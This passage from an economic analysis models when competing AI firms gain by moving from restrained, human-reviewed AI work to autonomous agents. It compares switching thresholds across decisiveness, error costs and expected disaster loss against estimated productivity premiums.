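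When only a few firms compete, more resources can make them safer because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. A policy that limits access to computing power could therefore reduce safety in such a market.

Neither model measures how strongly competition affects real companies. But both agree in direction with the earlier calculation in which a more crowded market lowered the threshold for firms that bear only their own errors.

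### Thresholds compared with measured premiums

For two equal firms, the last table varies decisiveness, the error bill and the expected loss from a shared disaster. This last input, *d*, is the average loss, as a fraction of the prize, that a firm would suffer from a disaster caused by its own AI if it switched and won. For example, a 2.5% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and does further harm equal to the prize's value gives a *d* of 5%. If the rival is restrained and the loser gets nothing, the switching firm's chance of winning must be at least (0.5 + *l*)/(1 - *d*) for switching to be worthwhile.

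The middle case has an *m* of 3, an error bill of 5% and a disaster loss of 5%, which gives a threshold of 11%. Each of the first three rows changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Value that favours switching | Threshold | Value that favours restraint | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | *m* = 10 | 3% | *m* = 1 | 38% |
| Error bill | 1% | 5% | 20% | 41% |
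| Disaster loss | 0% | 7% | 30% | 54% |
| All three | As above | 0.4% | As above | None suffices |

The rough estimates of the premium range from 11% for saved review time to 25% for Claude Code's autonomous mode, and this whole range lies between the two thresholds in every row. With two of the three inputs at their middle values, a firm with a premium in this range should switch if the third input takes the value that favours switching, and stay restrained if it takes the value that favours restraint. When all three inputs are at their middle values, a 25% premium justifies switching and an 11% premium is almost exactly at the threshold.

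A premium of 58%, as in the example of monitoring training runs, would justify switching in every row except the last. Few firms could expect a premium that large across all their work while agents still fail at most inference coding. The threshold can also fall once a rival has switched. With a disaster loss of 30%, made up of a 15% risk and harm equal to the prize, it falls from 54% to 27%.

Over these ranges, the disaster loss moves the threshold most, from 7% to 54%. The ranges are judgements, though, and a wider range for another input could make that input matter more. High costs can also make switching unprofitable at any premium, whereas low decisiveness only raises the premium required, unless output has no effect on winning. When costs are small, doubling all of them raises the threshold about as much as halving *m*. A firm that knows its error costs well but has only guessed at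 *m* would therefore learn more by studying how its customers respond to quality than by refining its cost estimates.
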